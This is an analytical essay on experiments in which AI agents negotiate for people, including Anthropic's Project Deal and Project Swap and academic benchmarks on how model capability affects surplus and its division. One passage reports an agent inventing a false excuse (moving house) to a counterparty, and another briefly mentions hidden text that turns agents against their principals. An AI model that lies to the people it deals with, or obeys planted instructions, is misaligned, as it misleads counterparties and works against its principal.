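After the trading, participants saw their results from all four runs and answered the survey. They scored the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7. A score of 4 was the midpoint, and the two ends of the scale stood for deals that wronged one side or the other. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Some deals could still have been unfair, because a 2 and a 6 also average 4. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

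Participants also ranked the four runs by everything they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 participants who had used Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher.

To see whether 17 of 28 differs from chance, suppose that the model made no difference, so that each person was equally likely to prefer either run. The probability that 17 or more of the 28 would prefer the Opus run is then

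P(X ≥ 17) = [C(28,17) + C(28,18) + … + C(28,28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.172

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 28. A split at least this uneven in either direction is twice as likely, at 0.345, which is the p-value that Anthropic reports. So 17 of 28 does not differ significantly from chance. It would have taken 20 of 28 to reach significance.

But the test could easily have missed a real preference. Even if 65% of all users would prefer their Opus run, a sample of 28 would produce 20 or more such rankings only about 31% of the time. The result is compatible with a true figure from about 41% to 78%. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that the people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out". The survey can't support that claim. It found no clear sign that they noticed, but its sample was too small to rule out that many of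 them did.

People who preferred the Haiku run were not necessarily mistaken either, because the runs differed in which goods people got as well as in what they paid. Someone who got a bike they wanted may reasonably rank that run first despite paying $5 too much. The fairness ratings are closer to a test of whether people can spot a bad price, and they were almost identical for the two models.

Participants could compare four outcomes for the same belongings, which made differences easier for them to notice than for users of a commercial agent, who see only the deal the agent made. But participants judged the mixed runs from a list of results and never had to keep the purchases.

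If users cannot recognise a weak agent by its results, they will have trouble deciding how much to pay for a better one. In their economic analysis of AI agents in digital markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users as trading off the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. Users can easily see the saved effort, and 46% of participants in Project Deal said they would pay for such a service, but it was hard for them to see how well their agents bargained.

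### Aggressive instructions made no measurable difference

Some volunteers used the interview to try to influence how their agent bargained. One told Claude to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Another wanted to be thought of as nice and "not a haggler", since the other traders were coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read all the interview transcripts and judge who had asked for an aggressive approach, then compared those volunteers' results with everyone else's.

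Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. The estimated effect of aggressive selling on the chance of a sale was 5.2 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.43. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.778.

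The agents did not simply ignore their instructions. Rowan's, for example, kept up its cowboy act through listings, offers and the sale of a toy dog. Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence for this comparison is weaker than the evidence that the model mattered. Opus was assigned at random, whereas people chose their own instructions, and their asking prices suggest that those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also could not compare the same person's results under different instructions, because each person's instructions stayed the same in every run.

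The estimates for instructions are also imprecise. For aggressive buyers, the p-value implies a confidence interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. This range includes the $2.45 that an Opus buyer saved, so aggressive instructions could have saved a buyer as much as the better model did without the experiment detecting it. Anthropic notes a tension with a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

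### Book trading in six offices

Changing only the instructions requires running the same market again, which Anthropic did in *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. After a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, each sent an agent onto an open trading floor, where it pitched the book, haggled and made deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy reading over the summer.

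Unlike Project Deal, this design checked how well the agents understood people's preferences. Participants ranked ten books by how much they interested them, and each agent ranked the same books based on the chat. On average, agent and participant agreed on which of two books ranked higher for 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation.

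It still leaves a lot of room for error. If an agent bargains perfectly and always obtains whichever of two books from such a list it ranks higher, it will get the one its principal likes less about 39% of the time. Better bargaining can't correct this and may make it worse, because a more skilled agent is more likely to get the wrong book when it ranks that book higher.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the participants. The duplicate snowboard in Project Deal was the same kind of mistake. What a principal gains or loses by using an agent therefore depends partly on how much the agent knows about them, however strong the model is.

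Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because the researchers set the instructions themselves and a lucky encounter between two agents affects the average less over dozens of reruns. The result shows only that the instructions Anthropic tried had a smaller effect than the models it tried. Instructions might matter more than the model in a comparison with a wider range of prompts and two nearly equal models.

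### Colleagues, small sums and one family of models

The participants in both projects were employees of an AI company, and those in Project Deal had volunteered to let an agent trade for them. They probably knew better than most people what to tell it. They were also dealing with coworkers, and at least one asked his agent to be considerate for that reason. Anthropic says it did not make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial.

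The agents could be trusting as a result. One offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that its principal had allowed it to spend anything under $5. A tougher seller would have used that information, but this one replied that it loved the idea of the balls going to a fellow Claude. In another exchange, an agent falsely claimed that it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. The false excuse did no harm among colleagues arranging a day with a dog, but a buyer who relies on an invented detail about a used car could lose money.

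It is hard to predict how the gap would change among strangers. Anthropic warns that agents in commercial markets may face deliberate manipulation, such as hidden text that causes an agent to act against its principal. If weaker models fall for this more often, the people they represent would lose more from a capability gap than they did in the office. Published prices and competing sellers would reduce that loss by limiting how much anyone can overpay.

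The sums were small as well, with a median price of $12, so few people had reason to give detailed instructions. People also could not approve or reject a deal before it was final, and Anthropic says agents should not work this way in the real world. For a car or a lease, most people would insist on seeing the terms first. Approval would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, but it would protect people less against a price that is 12% too high if they are generally as poor at spotting one as the fairness ratings suggest.

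Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 come from the same provider and generation, so the comparison in Project Deal does not mix differences in capability with differences in provider or age, as many of the tournament pairings did. But because it covers only two models, it can't show whether a gap half as large would have half the effect, or whether Opus would have done as well against an agent from OpenAI or Google.

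There were also only two mixed markets, and all the agents in each competed for the same goods, so the hundreds of deals are not independent tests. Anthropic tested the model's effect on seven outcomes, including the ranking of runs. Under a strict correction for seven tests, only the difference in the number of deals is significant, with a p-value below about 0.007. This correction is conservative when outcomes are related, and all three price estimates favour Opus, so it casts more doubt on the exact dollar amounts than on the direction of the effect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) mentioned Project Deal as an early step and acknowledged that much remains uncertain about how agents will interact on a large scale.

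Finally, Anthropic was studying its own products, and it benefits commercially from a finding that its most capable model pays for itself. Several features of Project Deal reduce this concern. The company assigned models at random and published the results that were not significant along with those that were. It also reported that customers may not notice when they have a weaker agent, which does not help sell the more expensive one. The price effects were in the same direction as those in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, which included no Anthropic models.

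## Whether capability enlarges the gains or shifts the shares

In Project Deal, the people with the stronger model got better prices, at the other party's expense, and made more deals, which can benefit both parties. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) uses the standard terms for this distinction, in which the integrative side of a negotiation is how much surplus an agreement generates and the distributive side is how the parties divide it. The two sides affect each other. In older two-party bargaining experiments, exchanging information could raise the joint gains, while tactics aimed purely at a larger share tended to lower them.

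Haggling over a single price reveals little about whether stronger models increase the parties' combined gains. To test that, researchers need games in which some agreements are worth more in total than others.

### Three games in which the total can change

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a more capable agent increases the joint surplus or extracts an unfair share from a weaker one. They tested this in games of item allocation, treaty bargaining and participatory budgeting. They varied the agents' Arena ratings and thinking budgets, the number of agents, and how strongly the agents' interests conflicted.

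Item allocation means dividing a set of items among agents who may value them differently. Suppose one agent values a lamp at 30 and a chair at 10, and the other values the lamp at 10 and the chair at 30. Their combined value is 60 if each gets its favourite and 20 if each gets the other item. If both value the lamp at 30 and the chair at 10, the combined value is 40 however they divide the items, and they can only compete for the lamp. Making the agents' preferences more alike makes such a game more competitive.

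In treaty bargaining, the agents negotiate the clauses of a text that will bind all of them. A country that cares mostly about fishing rights can give way on tariffs to one that cares mostly about tariffs, and both gain. There is less room for such trades when the countries want opposite things on the same important clause.

In participatory budgeting, agents choose which shared projects to fund from limited money. Poor coordination can leave them with nothing. If two agents have 50 each and two projects cost 80 each, they can build one project together, but they build nothing if each puts its money into a different one.

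Zhang and colleagues reported on these games in an April 2026 Princeton thesis and at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the thesis, more competition lowered the agents' combined payoff, and higher capability generally raised an agent's own payoff, though the mechanism varied by game.

### The exploitation index and Lindahl cost sharing

The thesis uses an exploitation index to judge whether the stronger agents took too much. The index compares outcomes with a fair baseline, which is the Nash bargaining solution in item allocation and treaty bargaining. In budgeting, the baseline is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays in proportion to what they gain from a shared project.

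Suppose a bicycle shed costs 60 and is worth 90 to one neighbour, a keen cyclist, and 30 to the other, who cycles occasionally. Its total value is 120, twice its cost, so if they pay in proportion to value, each pays half of what the shed is worth to them. The keen cyclist pays 45 and the other neighbour pays 15, so they gain 45 and 15. If they split the cost equally, the keen cyclist gains 60 and the other neighbour gains nothing.

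Economists think of these payments as personal prices. Everyone gets the same amount of a shared project, so the prices have to differ, whereas in an ordinary market everyone faces the same price and buys a different amount. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) applies the idea to budgets chosen by people who rank the options, combining personal prices with a common allocation.

The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same outcome. The shed creates a surplus of 60, and the Nash solution with payments would give each neighbour 30, so the occasional cyclist would pay nothing and the other neighbour would bear the whole cost. If the occasional cyclist instead agrees to pay 10 and the other neighbour 50, they gain 20 and 40 respectively. The occasional cyclist gains 5 more than under Lindahl sharing but 10 less than under the Nash solution. A difference in the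 index between budgeting and the other games may therefore partly reflect the choice of baseline.

Wasted surplus also complicates the comparison, because the Nash baseline assumes that the parties realise all the available gains. If those gains are 100, the baseline is 50 each. A stronger agent that always takes 55% of the realised gains would get 44 if the pair realised 80, which is less than the baseline. If the pair realised 95, it would get about 52 and appear to exploit its counterpart, although its share would be the same. Telling a harder bargain from a more efficient one therefore also requires knowing each agent's share of the realised gains.

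### More efficiency and more extraction

Zhang and colleagues found that as capability rose, joint efficiency increased and stronger agents extracted more surplus from weaker ones. The crossover from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of models available at the time. The abstract gives the direction of both effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether the weaker agents usually ended up with more or less.

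A more capable model can enlarge the total gains, shift the shares, or do both. Suppose two evenly matched agents split a total of 80, with 40 each. One principal then upgrades to a stronger model, and the total rises to 90. The stronger side's payoff rises to 54, while the weaker side's falls to 36. At its old share of 50%, the weaker side would have received 45, so the larger total added 5 to its payoff and the smaller share subtracted 9. A share of 40/90, or 44.4%, would have kept its payoff at 40.

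The weaker side loses if its share shrinks by a larger factor than the total grows. In the example, the total grows by 12.5% and the weaker side's share falls by 20%, from 50% to 40%, so it gets 1.125 × 0.8 = 0.9 of what it had.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the example, the stronger side could give the weaker side any amount between 4 and 14, and both would be better off than before the upgrade. But it has no reason to do so unless the weaker side can refuse the deal or deal with someone else.

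The effect of capability also depends on the game. According to one version of the workshop abstract by Zhang and colleagues, the effect becomes non-monotone at high competition, so a more capable model sometimes does worse than a less capable one. The other version omits this claim, so the finding deserves less weight than the two main effects. The finding would make sense if general ability mostly helps agents find good trades, since agents who want the same things have few to find.

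The thesis and the workshop paper differ on treaty bargaining. The thesis lists treaty bargaining and item allocation as the games with the strongest signs of exploitation, whereas the workshop paper reports that treaty bargaining is more stable under capability gaps than the other two games. Neither abstract explains the difference. Both could be right if stronger agents take well over the baseline in treaty bargaining but a wider gap adds little to the excess. For example, an excess of 10 points at every gap would be more stable, and larger on average, than one that grew from 0 to 15 points as the gap widened. The results may also have changed as the researchers added games or revised their measures. It is therefore uncertain which of the three games is most open to exploitation.

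The thesis found that outcomes in budgeting depended more on coordination when money was scarce. A project that isn't funded produces no gains for a stronger agent to claim.

Longer thinking did not reliably help when the same model was given different thinking budgets. Reasoning models may still have an advantage, since o3, which OpenAI trained differently from GPT-4.1, came first in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues. But more calculation is of limited use when an agent lacks facts about the other side.

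### One price against opponents of known type

TERMS-Bench makes it possible to measure how much those missing facts matter. In each episode, the simulated counterpart has a reservation value, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, all of which the agent has to infer from prices and messages (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, 2026). Two thirds of the episodes have a bargaining zone. Price is the only issue, so an agent can increase the total gain only by closing a deal that would otherwise fail.

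The results allow a direct comparison between creating and claiming value. In completed deals, the counterpart receives the part of the surplus that the agent does not, so its share equals the deal rate minus the agent's share.

| Agent | Deals reached | Agent's part of the possible surplus | Counterpart's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 33.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
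| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 29.9% |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro would benefit both sides, because almost half of the deals would no longer fail. Replacing Doubao with Claude Opus 4.6 would add nothing to the total but move about 17 points of the surplus from the counterpart to the agent. A counterpart does slightly worse against Opus than against GPT-4o-mini, even though the realised total is nearly twice as large with Opus. The example with 80 and 90 shows the same pattern.

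Once a model closes nearly every feasible deal, better play in a one-price negotiation can only change how the two sides split the gains. Twelve of the 13 models had reached that point, with deal rates of 95% or more. But the better negotiators among these twelve were not always the generally more capable models, as the small Gemma model's good result shows.

To find out what limited the models, Zhang and colleagues first gave them, in some runs, the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden characteristics, which is the best that any inference from its behaviour could achieve. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap to an ideal negotiator, so even if more thinking improved its inferences, better inferences would help it very little. Telling the model the true characteristics closed the whole gap. For GPT-4o-mini, even the true characteristics closed only about 2%, so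 its main problem was acting on what it knew.

All 13 models obtained less surplus when the counterpart's wording revealed its stance than when the wording was uninformative. The loss ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, though for four models it could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the losses to agents conceding too much when the counterpart sounds warm and reacting poorly to pressure.

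In a version with prices and descriptions from 831 Amazon products, eleven of the models finished in nearly the same order as in the original test, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Models in the upper half tended to do better than before, and those in the lower half worse. Stronger models may make better use of a published reference price, so giving both sides the same market data might not narrow the gap between them.

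Another version cast the agents as merchants with resale values and costs. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the available profit and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the scenarios, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. When the researchers chained such deals together and added running costs and limited cash, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions, while the five strongest models never went bankrupt.

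### Easy deals and rare good contracts

AgenticPay, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests integrative bargaining. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental, and range from one buyer and one seller to markets with several of each. The agents see product images and exchange messages along with complete contracts, which include a price and other terms such as return policies and lease lengths. They reach a deal when both propose the same contract.

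Someone who knew both sides' preferences could easily find the best contract. For example, if an extra month of lease benefits the tenant more than it hurts the landlord, the longest permitted lease creates the most surplus. But the agents have to discover such differences through conversation.

The five models usually reached a deal. They ran out of time in 0.6% to 8.2% of the tasks, and their negotiations lasted only 3.2 to 6.6 rounds on average. But the average share of the possible surplus that their contracts realised ranged from only 57% for InternVL3-38B, an open model, to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

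The benchmark's main score, on which Gemini got 42.3 out of 100, mixes creating value with dividing it evenly. Its largest component is

Q = 4 × r_b × r_s

where r_b and r_s are the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest possible surplus. A contract that realises the whole surplus and splits it 80 to 20 has Q = 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. A contract that wastes a fifth of the surplus and splits the rest equally has Q = 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. A low score can therefore mean waste, a lopsided split or both.

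Liu and colleagues also report the size of the joint gains separately from how evenly they were divided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within about 5% of the maximum surplus in 21.2% of its agreements, more often than any other model, but many of these agreements were lopsided. GPT-5.4 came that close in only 14.5% of its agreements. Yet the two models reached efficient and reasonably balanced contracts about equally often, in 8% to 9% of cases, and no model exceeded 8.9%. A model can thus be better at finding joint gains without dividing them more evenly.

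The same model plays every side in AgenticPay, so the results show what happens when both principals upgrade rather than only one. Stronger models tended to create more surplus. Liang and Xu also found that efficiency rose with capability, reaching about 99% for flagship models. Their supply-chain contracts evidently left far less surplus undiscovered than AgenticPay's, so the size of the benefit depends on how hard good terms are to find.

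Agents may miss surplus even when they understand the other side. In the multi-issue negotiations studied in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could mostly work out what the other side wanted but did not use that knowledge to plan their offers. Opening offers and the agents' tendency to accommodate the latest message had more influence on the outcome. If the same is true in AgenticPay, a model that understands its counterpart better would not necessarily find better contracts.

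### Counteroffers that shrink the total

An agent can also destroy surplus by trying to claim more of it. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied this in an exchange of two resources without money. Suppose A has two units of X and B has two units of Y. A values each X at 1 and each Y at 3, while B values each X at 5 and each Y at 2. Swapping everything creates the largest total value, but A prefers to keep one X while still getting both Y.

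| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two X for two Y | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| One X for two Y | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If B has offered the full swap and A counters with the smaller one, A's gain would rise by 1 and B's would fall by 5. Erdogan and colleagues call such a counteroffer extractive. B still gains a little and may accept. If the agents could use money, A could propose the full swap plus a payment of 1 from B, which would give A the same total gain of 5 without reducing the combined gain. Capability gaps may therefore waste more surplus in barter than in sales, where a stronger agent can take its extra gain through the price.

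The researchers compared negotiations in which each agent knew only which resource the other valued more with negotiations in which it knew the other's exact values. When two GPT-6 Sol agents knew the exact values, their total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum. In the markets where B had better opportunities for extraction, extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B gained 11.1 points and A lost 22.5, so the total fell by 11.4 points.

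Exact values also reduced the total for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but they increased it for the older Grok 4.3 and for Claude Sonnet 5, whose total rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. A likely explanation is that models that already find good exchanges from rough information have few left to find, so they use the exact values mainly to claim more. Increasing the number of resources to ten made good exchanges harder to find, and exact values then raised the total for nine of the ten models and hardly changed it for GPT-6 Sol.

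Extractive counteroffers don't always lower the total, since the other side can reject them. GPT-6 Luna made more of them when it knew the exact values, yet its total rose from 68.9% to 79.0%.

These results come from pairs of identical agents, so the difference between A and B reflects their opportunities, not a capability gap. Erdogan and colleagues also tested mixed pairs drawn from four models. Exact values lowered the total by 9.6 points for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash when one side had better opportunities for extraction, but raised it by 10.8 to 23.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 across all the markets. These figures measure the pair's combined surplus, averaged over both assignments of models to roles, so they don't show which model got more of it.

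## When provider, role and patience outweigh capability

Liang and Xu test both efficiency and division using supply-chain contracts that combine a quantity, which creates value, with a payment, which only transfers it. In 9,840 negotiations with models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the models' capability tier clearly affected how much surplus they created. Capability tier was a poor predictor of who received the surplus, which depended more on the provider, each model's role and how patient each agent was supposed to be.

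### A quantity, a payment and a secret

A seller produces goods for 30 apiece, and a buyer resells them for 60. They negotiate over the number of units, q, and the total payment, T. The buyer orders before demand is known and earns nothing from unsold units. Some buyers face an average demand of 80 units and others an average of 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The buyer knows which kind it is, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Their expected profits are

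buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

seller: T − 30q

where D is demand and E[min(D, q)] is the average number of units the buyer will sell. The payment cancels when the two profits are added, so the surplus depends only on the quantity. The best order equals average demand, because at that point one more unit costs 30 and has an even chance of selling for 60. For a high-demand buyer, an order of 80 units creates an expected surplus of about 2,161, and an order of 40 creates only 1,200. For a low-demand buyer, the best order of 40 units creates about 961.

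A high-demand buyer has a reason to hide its demand, since a seller who knew of it would ask for more money. But to pass as a low-demand buyer, it has to order less, which wastes surplus.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Feng, Lai and Lu worked out for this kind of bargaining in 2015. In it, each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs after every offer. Two ideal negotiators would settle in 1.25 rounds on average and waste almost no surplus. If the buyer opens, the seller can infer its demand from the size of its order, because a low-demand buyer orders slightly less than 40 units and a high-demand buyer would lose too much by doing the same. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round.

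The prompts gave the agents the payoff formulas and the probabilities, but no advice on which contract to offer. The agents could send messages with their offers, and both earned nothing if they had no deal after ten rounds. Each model first bargained with itself 240 times. The three providers' flagships played each other in a further 1,440 negotiations, and GPT-5.2 played GPT-5-mini in 480. The remaining negotiations tested variations of the game.

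### What capability governed

The self-play results differ by tier as follows.

| Tier | Deals reached | Efficiency | Loss-making contracts | Average rounds | Efficiency after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 | 65.4% |

The agents had instructions not to accept a loss, so the contracts in the fourth column are clear failures. In one, a low-demand buyer offered 2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left it a small profit, but its expected revenue was about 2,161. Over all tiers, buyers accepted losses in 5.1% of deals and sellers in 1.4%, probably because a seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, while a buyer has to estimate its sales.

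Individual models differ widely from the baseline average. GPT-4o-mini was involved in loss-making contracts in 36.2% of its deals and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 2.9%. The first two were the only models of the nine that do not generate reasoning before they answer. Capability thus seems to matter here mostly up to a threshold, above which reliability improves little. Since those two models are also the oldest, the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

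In the last column, where each extra round reduces the value of a deal, the flagships' lead disappears because they made better contracts but took longer to reach them. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, realised 98.7% of the surplus before the reduction for delay and 50.8% after it, the lowest of any model. A firm that lets two agents finish on their own loses almost nothing by the delay, since they exchange offers within seconds, but three rounds instead of one could be expensive if a manager has to approve every offer.

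### Within one family, the stronger model gains in both roles

GPT-5.2 got better terms than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3% of the surplus, and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 41.9%. Against a GPT-5-mini buyer, a GPT-5.2 seller got 64.8%, and a GPT-5-mini seller got 58.1%. When the two models played each other, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average as the seller, and GPT-5-mini earned $680 in the same role. Negotiations also lasted longer with GPT-5.2 as the seller (2.46 rounds versus 2.03), which suggests it held out for a better price.

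The advantage did not reduce efficiency. Mixed pairs realised 96.8% of the surplus and homogeneous pairs 96.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The direction of the advantage matches the result of Project Deal, in which Anthropic found that its larger model got better prices than its smaller one. However, Liang and Xu tested only one such pair and did not pair strong and weak models from Google or Alibaba.

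### Across providers, the order can reverse

When a model bargained with itself, the buyer's share varied widely by provider, averaging 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI's three models all fell between 38% and 42%, but the Qwen models ranged from 53% for the baseline to 91% for the flagship. The flagship accounts for most of Qwen's high average, so that average is weak evidence of a trait shared by all of the provider's models.

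Self-play also can't show which provider's models capture more of the surplus, since the Qwen3-Max buyer's 91% share could come from a very tough buyer or a very soft seller. Negotiations between flagships from different providers help settle this. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus in these negotiations and in self-play.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 as buyer | Gemini 3 Pro as buyer | Qwen3-Max as buyer |
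|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max got more from each of the three sellers than the other two models did, but as a seller it gave away more to every buyer than they did. Over all opponents and both roles, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 55% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 49% and Qwen3-Max 46%.

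Qwen3-Max was a better buyer than Gemini against the same sellers, although Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in these mixed pairs. As buyers against the other two providers, Gemini averaged 66.7% and Qwen3-Max 60.2%, but Gemini's average includes games against the soft Qwen seller, while Qwen3-Max's does not.

The clearest case of a capable model doing poorly is Qwen3-Max as a seller. Qwen3-Max is Alibaba's flagship and ranks one tier above GPT-5-mini, a mid-tier model. When selling to GPT-5.2 under the same conditions, Qwen3-Max kept 33.6% of the surplus and GPT-5-mini kept 47.7%.

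The choice of model matters more than the role swaps suggest. When GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max exchanged roles, the buyer's share changed by only 7 points, the smallest shift among the three pairs of flagships, because Qwen's strength in buying largely offset its weakness in selling. A firm that only buys is not affected by that weakness, and against a GPT-5.2 seller it would have got 21 points more with Qwen3-Max than with GPT-5.2.

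Who made the first proposal mattered little. Across all nine models in self-play, buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when the seller did. Ríos and colleagues could not separate the effect of role from that of the order of play, but here the order varied and large differences between roles remained.

### What patience is worth in theory

Bargaining theory usually expresses patience as a discount factor. If an agent's factor is 0.9, a gain of 100 in the next round is worth 90 to it now. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein showed how two fully informed, perfectly rational parties would divide a surplus if they took turns making offers and both disliked waiting.

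Suppose the surplus is 1, the party that proposes first has the discount factor d1 and the responder has d2. Let x be what the first party gets when it is its turn to propose, and y what the second gets when it proposes. The responder can always refuse and make its own offer in the next round, which is worth d2·y to it now. The proposer has to leave it that much and keeps x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning y = 1 − d1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

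x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If the proposer has a discount factor of 0.9 and the responder has one of 0.8, the proposer gets 0.2/0.28, or 71.4%. If the less patient party proposes instead, it gets 0.1/0.28, or 35.7%, and the more patient party gets 64.3%. The more patient party therefore gets more than half in either role, and gains about 7 percentage points by making the first offer. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6%.

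The two parties in this calculation are equally skilled negotiators, and the whole difference in their payoffs comes from how much each loses by waiting. An experimenter who did not control for patience could easily mistake it for skill.

### The 90% figure

Liang and Xu gave the agents four combinations of discount factors and told each agent both factors. The next table compares the buyer's average share in self-play with the equilibrium prediction.

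| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share among the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% |

The agents reacted to patience far less than the theory predicts and stayed closer to an even split. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have reduced the buyer's share by about 26 points, but the share barely changed. Only the extreme value of 0.4 had a visible effect.

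The researchers then divided the explained variation in the buyer's share among patience, model tier, the buyer's demand and who proposed first. Patience accounted for 90% of it and tier for 8%. For efficiency, tier accounted for 66% and patience for 7%. Liang and Xu conclude that capability creates value, while patience determines how the agents split it.

The 90% depends on the patience values tested, which varied widely. At 0.4, a party loses 60% of its gain by waiting one round. If the experiment had included only the first two rows of the table, where the average shares were 51.5% and 51.3%, patience would have explained almost none of the variation. With even more extreme values, it might have explained more than 90%. Patience could therefore matter much less in a market where all firms are about equally patient.

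The four factors together explained only 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share, so patience accounted for about 14% of the total variation. Provider was not one of the four factors, but it would probably have explained at least as much as patience. The average buyer shares for the three providers were 40%, 50% and 70%, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, compared with 11 for the four patience averages.

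The 8% for tier comes from self-play, so it shows only that the split changes little, on average, when both principals upgrade together. It doesn't measure the effect of a capability gap. The mixed pairs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini are better evidence of that effect. Swapping the two models moved the buyer's share by about 17 points, while going from the least to the most favourable patience condition for the buyer moved it by about 40. Patience still had two or three times the effect, but it took a difference in patience between 0.9 and 0.4 to produce it.

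### Patience as a setting

In the experiment, an agent's patience was only a number in its prompt, so a principal could misstate it. Liang and Xu examined whether principals would earn more by doing so. When the true patience factor was 0.9, sellers did best on average with the honest number, whichever of the nine models they used. Five of the nine models earned more as buyers when the prompt made them less patient than their principals. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 and GPT-5-mini 234 from the change, out of an average possible surplus of about 1,561.

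This conflicts with Rubinstein's formula, in which impatience only ever reduces a party's share. For some models, this may be because an impatient agent settled sooner or failed less often. The gains are also somewhat inflated by luck, because the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models instead did better as sellers if they appeared more patient than they were.

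A firm could not simply copy this, because the prompts gave each agent the other side's discount factor as a fact, whereas a real counterpart would have to be convinced of it. The difference between a discount factor and an instruction also helps to reconcile the strong effect of patience with Project Swap, in which Anthropic found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. A discount factor changes what each offer is worth, and both sides in this game knew both factors, whereas an instruction about how to bargain leaves the payoffs unchanged.

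### Numbers only, no discounting and more reasoning

Differences between providers might come from how their models talk, since a model trained to be agreeable could give in to a friendly message. To test this, Liang and Xu repeated the 2,160 self-play negotiations with only numerical offers. Agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and efficiency from 95.4% to 92.8%, so messages helped the agents a little. The differences between providers persisted. GPT-5-mini's buyer share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, which removed its tilt towards the seller, while Google's mid-tier and flagship models moved towards the seller. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change. Language is part of the explanation for some models, but the rest of the pattern must come from the offers they make and accept.

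In another 540 negotiations, the prompts left out discounting. With no penalty for delay, both discount factors in Rubinstein's formula equal 1, so the formula becomes 0/0 and no longer predicts a single division. The agents took 4.02 rounds on average instead of 3.39, but were about as efficient as before. The Qwen models still gave the buyer the largest share and OpenAI's models the smallest, so the providers' models differ even when patience cannot affect the division.

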